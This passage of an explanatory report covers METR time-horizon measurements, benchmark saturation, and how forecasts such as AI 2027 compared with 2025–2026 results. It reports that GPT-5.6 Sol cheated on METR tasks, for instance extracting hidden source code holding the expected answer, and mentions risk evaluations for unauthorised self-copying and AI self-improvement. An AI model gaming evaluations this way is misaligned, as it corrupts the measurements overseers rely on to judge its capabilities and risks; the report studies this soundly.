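| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

Each new value lies within the uncertainty of the old one, but the older model's horizon went down and the newer models' went up, so progress looks faster. Among models released since 2023, the horizon's estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Over two years, the horizon would grow 21-fold at the old rate and 48-fold at the new one. The two trends are based on slightly different sets of models, but METR attributes the changed estimates mainly to the tasks and to chance.

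The estimated growth rate also depends on the starting date. On the new tasks, METR's doubling times imply growth of about sevenfold a year since 2023 and 17-fold a year since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecaster's post about the update, puts the current rate at about tenfold a year and treats it as a sign that artificial general intelligence could be about three years away. That forecast includes an expected slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

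### Running out of long tasks

A time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but METR can measure one only with tasks long enough for agents to fail. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of those; the other times are estimates. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes even the enlarged collection as nearly saturated.

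In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, relaying a report by The Decoder, puts the model's time horizon at at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

Cheating made the next measurement worse. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same basic harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon depends on how METR counts such runs:

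| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every 131 days, a 24-fold increase would take about 20 months. Leaving out the runs doesn't solve the problem either, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three values as a robust measurement.

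### Scores in judgements about risk

METR also uses time horizons to judge whether a new model could be dangerous. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. This was on trend, and METR had already judged that small further advances were unlikely to let a model automate AI research or copy itself without permission. Partly for that reason, it concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5.

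The horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was too uncertain to support such a conclusion. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It judged that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, so it didn't believe the model had reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

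OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines its risk levels by what a model would allow people to do, so no benchmark score determines them automatically. Under the 2023 version, a model could reach "high" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks by giving meaningfully better help to anyone with basic training who wanted to create such a threat. Scores are still part of the evidence, so OpenAI tracked its models on SWE-bench.

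### How past forecasts compare with the results

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and soon surpassing people at everything. It bases its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 largely on extending straight-line trends, including those in benchmark scores. Epoch AI published a survey in which 421 people forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Most respondents had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

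The survey figures below are medians from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Where available, the table uses starting scores that include OpenAI's o3. Cybench is a set of cybersecurity tasks, and RE-Bench is a set of open-ended machine-learning problems on which a score of 1 matches human experts.

| Forecast | Benchmark | Starting score | Predicted | Actual | Result |
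|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, mid-2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*, mid-2025 | OSWorld | 38% | 65% | 62% in late September | Slightly too fast |
| Survey, end of 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Survey, end of 2025 | OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Survey, end of 2025 | Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
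| Survey, end of 2025 | FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| Survey, end of 2025 | RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |

Measured in log-odds, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose about half as much as the survey predicted, and scores on Cybench rose nearly twice as much as predicted. Some forecasters had expected SWE-bench Verified scores to be close to a presumed limit of around 90%, because benchmark scores tend to approach their limit quickly once they start to climb. That limit later proved wrong, and Claude Opus 4.8 passed the predicted 88% about five months after the forecast date. Some forecasters expected developers not to report high Cybench scores, because these might attract scrutiny of their models' hacking abilities.

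*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which AI Futures Project grades its own scenario, reports that the SWE-bench Verified score rose by 2.5 points, compared with a predicted 13. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a forum post, judges the forecast less harshly because it accepts scores from systems that make several attempts in parallel and pick the best. By that standard, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 80% in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% in late September, so progress was only weeks behind the forecast. A commenter objected that the best score in the public ranking in April 2025 had been 65.4%, which suggested that the forecast never referred to parallel attempts.

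The OSWorld forecast is harder to grade because XLANG Lab replaced the original benchmark with OSWorld-Verified between the forecast and the result. According to *Checking in on AI-2027*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 28% to 36% on the new version, while OpenAI's Operator fell from 38% to 31%. Both changes are larger than the three-point gap between forecast and result. The verdict on the survey's OSWorld forecast is firmer because, although the 72.6% result was for a composite system, an earlier result of 66.3% had also beaten the forecast.

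AI Futures Project estimates that the world moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace across all its numerical predictions, including those about money and computing power. That figure averages the categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the 15 are about computing power. If progress stayed at 65%, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project expects slower growth in computing power and staff, which would move the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

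METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central path in the project's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on the project's published graph, which contained an error. The central path reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR can't confirm or refute a horizon that long with its current tasks.

Forecasters were worse at predicting effects outside the benchmarks. Survey respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did.

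People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate in the survey than those who expected them later. The two groups may disagree more about what benchmark scores mean than about how high they will be. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects human-level machines to take decades. A key difference between them is how much they think benchmark progress shows about progress toward such machines, so better predictions of SWE-bench scores wouldn't settle their disagreement.

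The Forecasting Research Institute runs larger comparisons of experts with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants who made forecasts in 2022. On 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so this result is weak evidence about who is better at predicting benchmarks. A newer panel, described in the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, will collect forecasts about AI from experts, superforecasters and the public over three years.

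### How long the benchmarks stayed informative

The dates below come from the scores in earlier sections. Those sections don't list every result, so some systems may have crossed 80% or 90% sooner.

| Benchmark | Released | Early best score | Above 80% by | Above 90% by | Release to 90%, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33% | November 2025 | September 2026 | 25 months |
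| OSWorld | April 2024 | 12% | May 2026 | July 2026 | 27 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% | February 2026 | July 2026 | 16 months |

ARC-AGI-2 had the shortest useful life, even shorter than the table suggests. In May 2025, its best score was still too low to distinguish from noise. Then the top score for a commercial model rose from 38% to 85% in about three months. SWE-bench Verified took 15 months to go from 33% to 81%, which is almost the same gain in log-odds.

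A steep slope could explain this. According to *A benchmark is a sensor*, tasks of similar difficulty make a benchmark very sensitive, but only to a narrow range of ability. Models fail nearly all of the tasks until they reach that range, and solve nearly all of them soon afterwards. At 13 to 16 ECI points a year, scores on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope would rise from 20% to 80% in about a year, while the same rise with WeirdML's slope would take more than two. SWE-bench Verified mixes five-line repairs with jobs that take hours, so it should saturate more slowly. But three months is fast even for a steep benchmark, and developers may also have trained heavily on similar puzzles.

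Scores can stop being useful before they reach the maximum. OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified after 18 months, when the best score was 80.9%, because of faulty tests and memorised answers. OSWorld lasted longest, at 27 months, but it needed a large repair in July 2025, so that period covers two versions of the test.

### What replacing a benchmark does to the trend

When models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, its makers usually publish a harder one, on which scores are lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld and completed 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. A chart that switched from one to the other would show a steep drop even though the model was the same.

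To join the two series, a forecaster has to know how much harder the new test is, and one model's scores on both tests aren't enough to work that out. The model's two scores differ by 2.97 in log-odds. If both tests had a slope of 0.2, OSWorld 2.0 would be about 15 ECI points harder, or roughly one year of progress. If both had a slope of 0.1, it would be about 30 points harder, or roughly two years. Estimating the slopes requires several models with scores on both tests that aren't close to 0% or 100%.

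Such models are scarce when a benchmark is new, because its makers choose tasks that current models fail. Ho and colleagues think their method therefore overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests. The first model to do well on such a test could then look more capable than it is, until other models catch up and the difficulty estimate falls. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index whenever it adds data, so a model's ECI can change without anyone retesting it.

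Developers also withdraw some older models before anyone runs them on the new tasks, which is partly why METR re-tested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. METR has no results on the new tasks for GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so its line from 2019 to the present joins their results on the old tasks to newer models' results on the new ones.
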